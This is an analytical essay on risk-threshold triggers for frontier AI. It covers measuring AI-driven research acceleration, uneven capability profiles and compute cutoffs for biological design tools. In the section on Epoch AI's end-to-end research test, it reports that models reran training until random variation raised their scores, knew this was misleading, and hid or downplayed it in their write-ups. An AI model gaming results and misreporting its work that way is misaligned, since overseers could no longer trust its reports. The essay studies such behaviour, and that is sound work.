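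The formula treats w as fixed, which is too pessimistic. Good researchers waste fewer experiments, write code that runs faster and learn more from small training runs. A very capable AI might do all of these better than people and so cut the waiting. But small runs can mislead. Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefit of some algorithms grows with the size of the training run, and a researcher who could do only small runs might overlook those algorithms.

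It is also uncertain whether the loop would keep speeding up. In a simple model, the number of chips is fixed, AI does all the research, and each doubling of the total research ever done doubles efficiency r times. When efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, but the next doubling takes more research. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first took six months, the next two would take about four and three months with r = 2, or 12 and 24 months with r = 0.5. The loop keeps speeding up only if r is above 1, and a shortage of experiments would lower r.

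Anthropic allows for both problems. It warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress, and its acceleration test requires signs that the trend will speed up further. Forethought concedes that very rapid progress without more chips "may well never happen". If it did happen, compute cutoffs would offer little protection, and rivals could no longer judge one another's progress by counting chips.

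A weak feedback loop would remove only part of the case for the trigger. Even a one-time doubling of the pace of AI progress, without runaway acceleration, would halve the time available to find unlisted dangers. A model that could do most AI research would also have impressive general skills, even if it had too few chips to build a successor.

### From AI research to laboratories and politics

Karnofsky's reasons for expecting AI to master AI research early are also reasons to doubt that other fields will follow soon. A biologist may wait weeks for cells to grow, and part of the skill is handling equipment. A robot can break when an experiment goes wrong. A political strategist gets a clear result only at an election, and can't rerun it. METR expects time horizons to differ between fields by several orders of magnitude, so AI could succeed at AI research years before it succeeds in any of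 these fields.

If automated AI research arrived long before other dangerous skills, the trigger would give plenty of warning, perhaps so much that people stopped taking it seriously. The trigger would miss a danger if some other dangerous skill arrived first. Karnofsky's argument about the order of abilities makes that less likely for research that needs physical experiments, but it gives no reason to expect AI research to come before every kind of persuasion or deception.

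Political work also varies more than the example of elections suggests. Karnofsky describes a test in which volunteers see either traditional advertising or messages from an AI, and researchers compare how many people in each group change their planned vote. Such experiments are fairly quick and cheap, so an AI could in principle improve at persuasion through trial and error, much as it does at programming. There is no comparable test for building a coalition or running a government.

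An automated AI researcher might not need to be good at biology or politics itself, because it could train another model that was. It might get far with published gene sequences or records of conversations, but better training methods can't supply measurements that no laboratory has made. This argument is therefore most convincing for fields that already have plenty of digital data, and least convincing where the missing knowledge is practical.

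Companies already use AI research as their main test when drawing conclusions about other fields. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that catastrophic risk from its models automating research in any domain was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim.

### Dangers that could come first

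The order in which abilities arrive can already be partly checked. In September 2026, OpenAI gave the model Astra a Critical rating for cyberattacks. Given the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Later that month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* still described building an automated AI researcher as a goal, so this grave danger arrived before AI research was fully automated.

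OpenAI was looking for that danger because cyberattacks were on its list. Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) found it odd that the company's August report also left cyberattacks out of its core threats, though he understood the argument that they are not catastrophic enough. Anthropic does test for hacking and restrict it by other means. If Anthropic had relied on its AI research threshold to catch dangers missing from its list, a model like Astra might not have triggered it.

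Hacking is close to programming, so one might expect AI to become good at both at about the same time. Other dangers need even less research skill. Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI that could sabotage important work, and it requires only "moderate capacity" for independent action and subterfuge, together with heavy reliance on the AI and wide access to sensitive systems. A company can increase that danger by giving an existing model more access, without any change in the model's research ability.

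Lower thresholds on AI research would help with some of these cases. AI would reach a threshold set at the level of a capable research assistant well before one set at replacing the whole staff, and the lower threshold could trigger broader testing without stopping development. It would still give no warning of a model that was poor at research but unusually persuasive.

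## Measuring how far AI research has been automated

Nobody can directly observe how much AI research is done by AI, so a threshold based on it is hard to apply. Developers and outside evaluators instead rely on tests of research tasks, staff surveys, counts of output such as merged code, and the trend in a capability index. Most of the public evidence concerns Anthropic, which said in August 2026 that it had not met its threshold and in November that it had.

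### Tests of research tasks

A research test gives a model an AI research task and scores the result. In *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's description of a set of tasks the company built from its own work, such as debugging research systems, running experiments and improving another model.

These tests are most useful while models fail them, because a model that can't debug a training run, for example, is unlikely to be replacing research engineers. Anthropic has largely lost this reassurance. The system card (technical report) published with its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 reported that the model succeeded on two of three research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests were saturated. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) said the company still rated the risk from automated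 research as low, but with less confidence.

A model might also do well on every task in a set but barely speed up AI research, because people still have to choose the questions and check the answers.

### Staff surveys and merged code

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what it would have been without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much (Anthropic, *When AI builds itself*). *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by November, staff were informally citing a gain of about 12 times from newer internal models.

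The March survey was an opt-in poll with fixed options on the company's chat system. The question included an example of a 1.25-fold gain, which may have influenced people's answers. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In early 2025, a METR trial randomly assigned open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower, according to METR researcher Kwa (2026). In May, METR (2026) raised this problem in its review of an earlier Anthropic survey, criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and concluded that the results were little evidence about the level of risk.

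Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests asking employees who have thought carefully about the question, even if they aren't a representative sample. It also suggests adjusting for low-value work that people do only because AI has made it easy.

Researchers can count code without relying on anyone's impressions. Compared with before 2025, Anthropic's contributors each merged about 2.5 times as much code in late 2025, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times as much in the second. But Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

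Kwa worked out what eight times as much code would mean if each line were as useful as before. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time on code, and that

research output = (code)^0.5 × (everything else)^0.5

If code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa also varied how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, and for plausible values this factor stayed between about 2.75 and 3.1.

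The estimate falls if AI writes longer code for the same job. In METR's trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although the margin of error was wide. Adjusting for that leaves 4.4 times as much code. If AI also helps less with the most important code, the gain in research output is about 1.8 to 2.1 times. Researchers may also be writing code that hardly matters, such as code to draw a diagram of all the tasks in a project. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, though others at METR disagree.

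Figures on how much staff use AI are even weaker evidence. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, but cautioned that such figures "do not measure research progress on their own".

Even an exact figure for researchers' productivity wouldn't show whether Anthropic had met its threshold, which concerns the pace of overall progress. Kwa converts one into the other with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

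speed of research = (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With research compute fixed, doubling the speed of research takes 3.5 times as much labour, counting the work of both people and AI. But overall progress also depends on training compute, so research on algorithms may have to go three times as fast for the overall pace to double, as in Anthropic's 81-fold example. By the same formula, tripling the speed of research takes 7.4 times as much labour.

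Cotra uses a slightly different formula and gets a range of four to nine times. She raises this to about ten for a company that has already kept up the faster pace for several months, because its researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic has put the figure at about 40. A true fourfold gain in productivity could therefore put a company more than halfway to the threshold or only a tenth of the way there.

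### The slope test

An index of capability over time avoids this conversion because it shows the pace of progress directly. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, and includes internal tests in it. The scores of Anthropic's leading models had risen in roughly a straight line, so a line twice as steep would mean that one year brought as much progress as two years had before.

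In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic fitted one line to the scores before a break point and another to the scores after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried more than one break point.

| Break point | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

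The earlier slope is almost the same in both rows. The ratios differ because a line that starts at Opus 4.6, released in February, covers only about two months before Mythos Preview. Over such a short period, one unusually good model can make the line very steep.

A single jump can look like an acceleration. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year and one model gets a one-time boost of five points. Two months after the previous model, the score is up 7.5 points, a rate of 45 points a year, so the ratio of the new rate to the old is 3. If progress then continues at the old rate, the ratio falls to about 1.7 after six months and 1.3 after a year. If the rate had doubled, the ratio would stay at 2 throughout, so the test can distinguish the two cases, but only after several more months.

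The score of the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, didn't settle the question. It was one point above the old trend, within the margin of error, while Mythos Preview had scored 5.8 points above it, or about five months' progress. This fits a one-time gain in Mythos Preview from a larger type of model. But Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 only nine days after Mythos Preview, so that model can't have helped much in developing Opus 4.7.

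### Working out the cause

Even a lasting rise in the slope doesn't show that AI caused it. The index would rise in the same way if a developer bought more chips, hired more people, trained a larger model or found a better method. The cause matters because Anthropic's threshold concerns acceleration from automation.

In April, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. The people responsible told the company in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were confidential. It concluded that AI was well short of doubling the pace of the company's progress, and that AI helped mostly with engineering and less with research judgement.

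Interviews can establish who had an important idea, but they are worse at detecting when AI helps hundreds of people a little each, for example by letting them fix faults a little sooner or run a few more experiments. They also can't show what the same people would have achieved without AI.

The cleanest way to measure how far AI research has been automated would be a randomised trial in which an AI company took AI away from some of its researchers for several months. But people become less willing to take part as AI becomes more useful, so such a trial gets harder to run just as automation becomes important. Kwa reports that METR could not run a new trial of this kind because software developers were too reluctant to work without AI.

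The cause of faster progress can also change while the slope stays the same. A new training method may raise the pace for a few months, and AI may then sustain that pace by finding further improvements. Anthropic came to describe its own progress in much the same way.

### From "less than a factor of 2" to a threshold met

Anthropic's second Risk Report came out on August 14 and covered the period up to July 15. By then, Claude was writing a large majority of the code Anthropic merged, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The report's leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2", as Zinner quotes it. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

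The private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was a factor of just under 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR read the private version and published its review on November 5. It agreed that the July models posed low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed what it called an "early warning threshold". These findings are compatible because a company can reach a level that warrants more caution before any of its models could cause a catastrophe.

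METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2, and it thought the public report had understated the speed-up. The uncertainty in any of these methods is far larger than that gap, so the indicator could not establish whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not yet done so.

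On the same day, METR published a separate study of how fast Anthropic's research was moving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks on the study, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

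The study included unreleased Anthropic models, which made the acceleration easier to see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models' scores rule that out. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a smaller increase in slope also fits the data well.

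| Way of estimating the change since October 2025 | Later slope divided by earlier slope |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay's jump at Mythos, then a new slope | 1.63 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. A regulator comparing companies would need to know which explanation is right.

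METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR should also have accounted for research compute, the chips that run experiments. When AI lets researchers test more ideas, a company has a strong reason to buy more chips. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for these chips cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

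Greenblatt's formula shows why the shares are hard to separate. If AI triples research labour, research goes 1.8 times as fast. If the company then triples its research compute to match, research goes three times as fast. The extra chips account for part of that speedup, but the company might not have bought them without the AI. Whether to attribute their contribution to AI is partly a matter of definition, and whether Anthropic's threshold is met could depend on the definition.

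Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that part of the speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort.

Outsiders can't resolve this from the published study, because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but it warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra notes that the redactions cover METR's reasons for thinking that AI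 is now the main cause, the point that decides whether the threshold has been crossed. She works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the private version. She read the public version as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR published its study, in an amendment to its prospectus (the document a company files before it sells shares to the public). Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it admitted that this had already happened and said it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold. It rested this judgement on its general pace of progress and its expectations for later models, not on observations of current ones.

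The policy allows Anthropic to rely on expectations, but the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, seems to contradict the filing, but it covers one model, while the filing covers the company's whole rate of progress. In the card, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to being able to replace its research staff. A company can expect to double its pace through a series of models even if none of them meets the threshold alone. A rule that checked each model separately at release could therefore miss the acceleration.

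### A research project from start to finish

Epoch AI's results from October look much less impressive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI can carry out a whole research project, from first idea to final analysis. Epoch AI asked models to invent a technique for the later stages of training and compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

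The two main models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the paper on that method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on GPUs, the chips used for AI, but no internet access. Epoch AI measured each model's improvement over a strong baseline and scored it as a share of the human method's improvement over the same baseline.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%. But its technique made training much slower, and with equal training time it achieved only 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying existing methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

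Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, although their reasoning showed that they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention its repeats. Counting the successes that AI agents report would therefore have overestimated automation, and checking every result takes up some of the time that AI saves.

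Newer models did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had apparently memorised from its training data. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method but gave up after several failed experiments. So the models still had difficulty carrying out good ideas, as well as coming up with them.

This is one test of one kind of invention, and the comparison is demanding. The human method had succeeded and its inventors chose to publish it, but many human teams with the same budget would probably have found nothing as good. The models also had to work alone, whereas Anthropic's researchers can choose the direction, spot a failing experiment and reject a misleading result.

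That difference largely reconciles the two sets of findings. AI can double the pace of research by doing much of the engineering while people supply judgement, even if it would make little progress without them. Epoch AI's test is relevant to the replacement part of Anthropic's threshold, and the slope to the acceleration part. By November the evidence pointed to a substantial speed-up at Anthropic, with AI probably an important cause, but not to full automation. In July OpenAI judged that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached even the High level for self-improvement, which describes AI as a very capable research assistant (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

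However, the two studies covered different models. Epoch AI's main results came from models released in the summer, while METR's data included unreleased models up to October. Epoch AI also found that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have, so scores that were low in October may soon rise.

### Early warning or late confirmation

The slope test is better at confirming an acceleration than at warning of one. METR dates the faster trend to October 2025, and Anthropic declared the threshold met 13 months later. Part of the delay is unavoidable, because a model's score reflects research its developers finished before training it.

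Random variation adds to the delay. If an index normally rises 15 points a year, doubling the pace adds only 1.25 points a month. On METR's graph, pairs of scores that dprkay takes to be versions of the same underlying model differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points. That is more than a month's extra progress, so evaluators need several months of scores before they can be confident that the pace has doubled.

Other evidence arrives sooner but is harder to interpret. Anthropic's staff were already merging 2.5 times as much code in late 2025, but the increase could have come from wordier code. A company's forecasts for its next models come earliest, and such forecasts finally led Anthropic to make its determination. But outsiders can't check a forecast that the company keeps secret. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that evidence about automated research depends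 almost entirely on what companies choose to release. It warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

If evaluators detect automation late, they could still have early warning of dangers in later models, but they would have less time to prepare than the trigger's designers intended.

Faster progress leaves less time to find unlisted dangers, whatever its cause, so a catch-all trigger could ignore the cause and apply sooner. A rule that required extra testing whenever the slope ratio exceeded 1.5 would have applied in April, when Anthropic published ratios of 1.86 and 4.3. Anthropic declared its own threshold met seven months later. The rule would also apply after a one-time jump that soon faded, so it would be better suited to requiring wider testing than to requiring a stop.

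## Uneven abilities and specialised models

Compute totals, capability indices and time horizons each describe a model with one number. That works well only if a model's overall level is a good guide to each of its abilities. Many models have uneven capability profiles. They are much stronger at some tasks than their overall level suggests and much weaker at others, and researchers often call them "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes pockets of high competence and holes of high error that users find hard to locate.

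A catch-all trigger based on general capability may miss a model that has a low overall score but is unusually strong in a dangerous field. It may also raise a false alarm about a model that has a high overall score but lacks a skill that the danger requires.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose that testers score two models on five abilities, and that a model becomes dangerous when its biology score passes 80.

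| Ability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 60 | 90 |
| Programming | 60 | 55 |
| Mathematics | 60 | 55 |
| Long-term planning | 60 | 50 |
| Vision | 60 | 50 |
| Average | 60 | 60 |

Only Model B is dangerous, but no cutoff on the average can separate it from Model A. A cutoff of 65 misses Model B, and a cutoff of 60 catches both models. A cutoff on biology alone would work, but only if someone had already identified biology as a risk.

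Adding more tests to the average makes it more general but less sensitive to any one ability. A 30-point gain in biology raises an average of five scores by six points, but an average of 20 scores by 1.5. Published indices work the same way. The Intelligence Index that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October combines nine tests with weights of 5% to 15%. A model that gains 20 points on a test with a 10% weight gains two points overall. None of the nine tests is specifically about hacking or pathogens, so a gain in either field might not affect the index.

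The overall score also depends on which tests go into it. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported in September that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on the previous version of the index. On the October version, Argon scored 50 and Astra 57. A rule with a cutoff of 52 would have covered both models in September and only Astra a month later.

### How uneven the leading models are

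Some of the clearest evidence of gaps in models' abilities comes from questions that people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 such questions, in families of four close variants. One question was how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged about 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

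These questions make models look worse at easy tasks than they usually are, because each family began with a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in a trial. The gap between a model's best and its consistent performance still matters for risk, even though miscounting mugs doesn't make a model dangerous. The top five models could solve every family within four tries. A hacker who can retry an attack needs only the model's best performance, while a long operation without human help depends on consistency.

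Some gaps in ability are much larger. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 were among the strongest models of their time at reasoning and programming, but they scored 10.6% and 3.5% on the 85 visual puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), where three people averaged 96.1%.

Models with similar overall scores can also differ sharply on one ability. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the index in November and GPT-6.2 Astra second. In the firm's later test of models controlling a simulated humanoid robot, Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Fable in 43, according to *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Every model could walk the robot to a goal, but none got any laundry to stay in the washing machine.

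Differences also appear within a single field. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were one point apart on the October index, but their scores on the roughly 100 programming tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) had a correlation of only 0.42. They differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks. Opus did better on eight of these and Astra on six.

A more worrying case for a trigger is a model that ranks well below the leaders but beats them at something. Gemini 4 Carbon led the index in late October with a score of 59, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scored 46. But on a test of office work, Kimi had a rating of 1678 and Carbon 1609, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). On the usual scale for such ratings, Kimi would win about 60% of direct comparisons. A trigger at an index score of 50 would have covered Carbon and exempted Kimi, even though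 Kimi was better at this work, and the same could happen with a dangerous ability.

An overall score can also rise while one ability does not improve. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the index, but no higher on the firm's separate index of coding agents. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 11 professional fields but found it weak at software engineering.

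### Biological design tools

Evaluators can give general-purpose models the same tests, but they often can't use those tests on biological design tools, the specialised models for which METR's template has a separate condition. A protein language model, for example, processes and generates strings of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, so it would score nothing on a general test and has no measurable time horizon.

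These tools can still matter for biological risk. A tool that predicts how a virus will mutate can help vaccine designers, but it could also help someone design a virus that evades immunity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the first use of AI to design the whole genome of a virus, although that virus infects bacteria, not people. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that researchers assessed 57 state-of-the-art tools for dangerous capabilities and put 13 in the category of highest concern. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* notes that some tools could make deadlier attacks possible, rather than just helping less skilled people carry out known ones.

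Biological tools use little compute because their tasks are narrow and they have less data to learn from. One of the largest, xTrimoPGLM-100B, has 100 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about a trillion tokens of protein data. The rule of thumb for training compute gives

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²³ FLOP

That matches the estimate in Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. The model did better than smaller protein models on most benchmark tasks and showed promise at creating new proteins with valid structures. Yet its training used only about a seventeenth of the European cutoff for compute.

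Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including some general-purpose ones. Few developers report training compute, but the table lists the known figures beside the legal cutoffs.

| Model or cutoff | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Smallest reported run for a biological model | 10¹⁷ |
| Executive Order 14110, biological cutoff (revoked) | 10²³ |
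| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10²³ |
| Largest reported runs for biological models | 10²⁴ |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10²⁶ |

Most of these tools will not reach the general cutoffs soon. Epoch AI found that the compute used for the largest protein language models was growing 3.7-fold a year, and the compute used for more specialised protein models 2.2-fold. At those rates, a successor to a protein language model now at 10²⁴ FLOP would reach the European cutoff in about 21 months. A successor to a specialised model with a tenth as much compute would take almost six years.

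Epoch AI also found that progress in biological models depends more on the amount and quality of data than on compute. So a small model trained on unusually good data could be more dangerous than a large one, and even a well-chosen compute cutoff could miss it.

### A lower cutoff for biology

Executive Order 14110 set a lower cutoff for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data" to deal with this. Epoch AI reviewed nearly 100 such models soon after the order and found that xTrimoPGLM-100B exceeded the cutoff by a factor of six. More than a dozen models were within a factor of ten of the cutoff, so lowering it to 10²² operations would have greatly increased the number of developers who had to report.

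The word "primarily" left a gap in the biological rule. If the developers of xTrimoPGLM-100B had added 1.1 trillion tokens of ordinary text to its trillion tokens of protein data, training would have taken about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but biology would have made up less than half the data. Only the general cutoff of 10²⁶ would then have applied, and the model would have been exempt despite training on just as much biological data. Epoch AI gives the real example of Galactica-120B, a language model for science. It took more than 10²³ operations to train and learned partly from biological databases, but probably fell outside the biological rule because most of its data was text.

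A rule could close this gap by counting all the compute a developer spends on biological data, regardless of its share of the total training compute. If 5% of a training run of 10²⁵ operations used biological data, the count would be 5 × 10²³, five times the old cutoff. The rule would also cover many general-purpose models with a lot of biological knowledge, which may be what a regulator wants.

Heim and Koessler doubt that a compute cutoff makes sense for specialised biological tools. Researchers have not established scaling laws for these tools as they have for language models. The tools also need about one-hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a cutoff low enough to catch them would cover many developers. Heim and Koessler think a cutoff could make more sense for large language models that focus on biology, but the evidence on these models is also thin. *Risky Business*,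 published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, warns that if officials look only at compute, safeguards may come only after the risk is apparent.

Rating each tool by what it can do, as the RAND project does, avoids relying on compute. But experts must examine the tools one by one, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 tools in 76 countries.

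A biological cutoff also depends on someone having first named biology as a risk. This makes it an entry on a risk list, with compute as the test, and not a catch-all trigger. A specialised model that posed a danger in an unlisted field would trigger neither the general cutoff nor the biological one.

### How to raise one ability

Developers and users can also make an ordinary model unusually capable in one field. The most direct way is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on data from that field. If a model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train and someone uses another 10²³ to fine-tune it on biology, its total compute rises by only 0.2%. The model may get much better at biology while its scores on other subjects barely change.

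About one in five models in Epoch AI's database are fine-tuned versions of an existing model, and 58 of them build on a single family of protein models, ESM-2. Fine-tuning can undo a safeguard. The developers of Evo 2, a large model of DNA, left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. Epoch AI warns that when a model's parameters are public, others can fine-tune it to restore an ability its developers excluded this way. A regulator who had assessed only the original model would not see the change.

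Tools can give a model a new ability without further training. An AI agent that is mediocre at protein design may be able to run a specialised program that is good at it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), agents can already choose among several biological tools and carry out basic operations with them, which could reduce the expertise people need to use them. In the worked example, Model A could reach Model B's level in biology by using such a program, while its own five scores stayed at 60. An agent and a program that are dangerous together might not set off a trigger when each is assessed alone.

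The software that connects a model to a task can matter as much as the model. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes tests of GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot. When the model chose from a menu of ready-made movements using text descriptions, it succeeded 25% of the time on a fairly simple test. When it controlled the robot's movements directly from camera images, it succeeded 90% of the time on a harder one. The gap is large enough to take seriously, even though the set-ups were small and the company that ran the tests sells AI services.

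A user can also combine several models. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 language models on 16 benchmarks and calculated how well a user could do by always picking the best answer from several models and several tries. Scores from a single model on a single run understate what such a user could achieve, partly because different models get different questions right. In practice, nobody can always identify the best answer, but an attacker comes closest in fields such as hacking, where results are easy to check.

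Testers can allow for all this by fine-tuning a model and giving it good tools before they measure it. They know which data and tools to try for a listed danger, but would have to guess for an unlisted one. A general score measured with general-purpose tools could still greatly understate what the model could do in one field.

### Whether unevenness shrinks as models improve

Supporters of general measures can reply that developers keep working on their models' weaknesses, so the models' abilities may become more even. Results on spatial reasoning, long a weak point of language models, support this. On *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about the relative positions of objects, compared with 87.2% for people. On questions about whether objects were within a certain distance, Astra scored 85.6% and people 71.3%. People and models answered different subsets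 of the questions, so the comparison is rough. Other visual tests remain hard for models, and *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent weaknesses on 2,876 questions that people find easy.

A general trigger can work even when a model's abilities are uneven. If every model had the same relative strengths and weaknesses, a regulator could predict each ability from the overall score. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern. The models it tested differed mainly in overall level, and nearly all were strongest in areas such as language and factual memory and weakest in areas such as planning.

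*AutoformBench* (2026), a test of translating advanced mathematics into a form that a computer can check, gives even stronger support. Of its 341 tasks, 129 were solved by all nine models tested and 59 by none. In 30 of the 36 possible pairs of models, the higher-scoring model solved at least 95% of the tasks that the lower-scoring one had solved. In a field like this, an overall score is a good guide to which tasks a model can do.

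In programming, by contrast, two models with nearly equal overall scores succeeded at quite different tasks. The two fields may differ partly because every leading developer trains models on mathematics, whereas success at programming depends more on the particular codebase. Abilities relevant to an unlisted danger could follow either pattern.

Even if ability profiles converge among leading models, they may not among specialised ones, because nobody is trying to make a protein model good at law or mathematics. Improving a model's weak abilities also doesn't reduce its strong ones, so a model could become more even overall and still have one ability that reaches a dangerous level before its general score reaches the cutoff.

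Researchers could test the reply by grouping models with about the same general score and measuring how much their other abilities differ. If the differences shrank from one year's models to the next, ability profiles would be converging. The tests would have to include hazards and unusual tasks that developers had not trained for, because convergence on popular benchmarks might show only that developers are competing on the same ones. Researchers could also repeat *AutoformBench*'s comparison of pairs of models in biology and hacking. If higher-scoring models also solved nearly everything that weaker ones could in those fields, a general trigger would be much more trustworthy there.

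### Whether a weak link blocks a dangerous project

A different reply is that strength in one ability isn't enough, because a dangerous project needs many abilities and will fail if any of them is too weak. Biological weapons are the usual example. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* divides such a project into six stages and notes that hands-on technical work is often the main barrier. The Belfer Center at Harvard likewise lists laboratories, trained staff, specialised equipment and experimental testing as remaining barriers to misuse.

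If this is right, a model's lowest relevant ability matters more than its highest. In the worked example, suppose some other danger requires a score of at least 55 in all five abilities. Model A meets this requirement, but Model B doesn't because its planning and vision scores are too low. A trigger based on the average score again treats them alike. The weak-link reply therefore makes it less serious to miss a high score in one ability, but it doesn't make the average a better measure.

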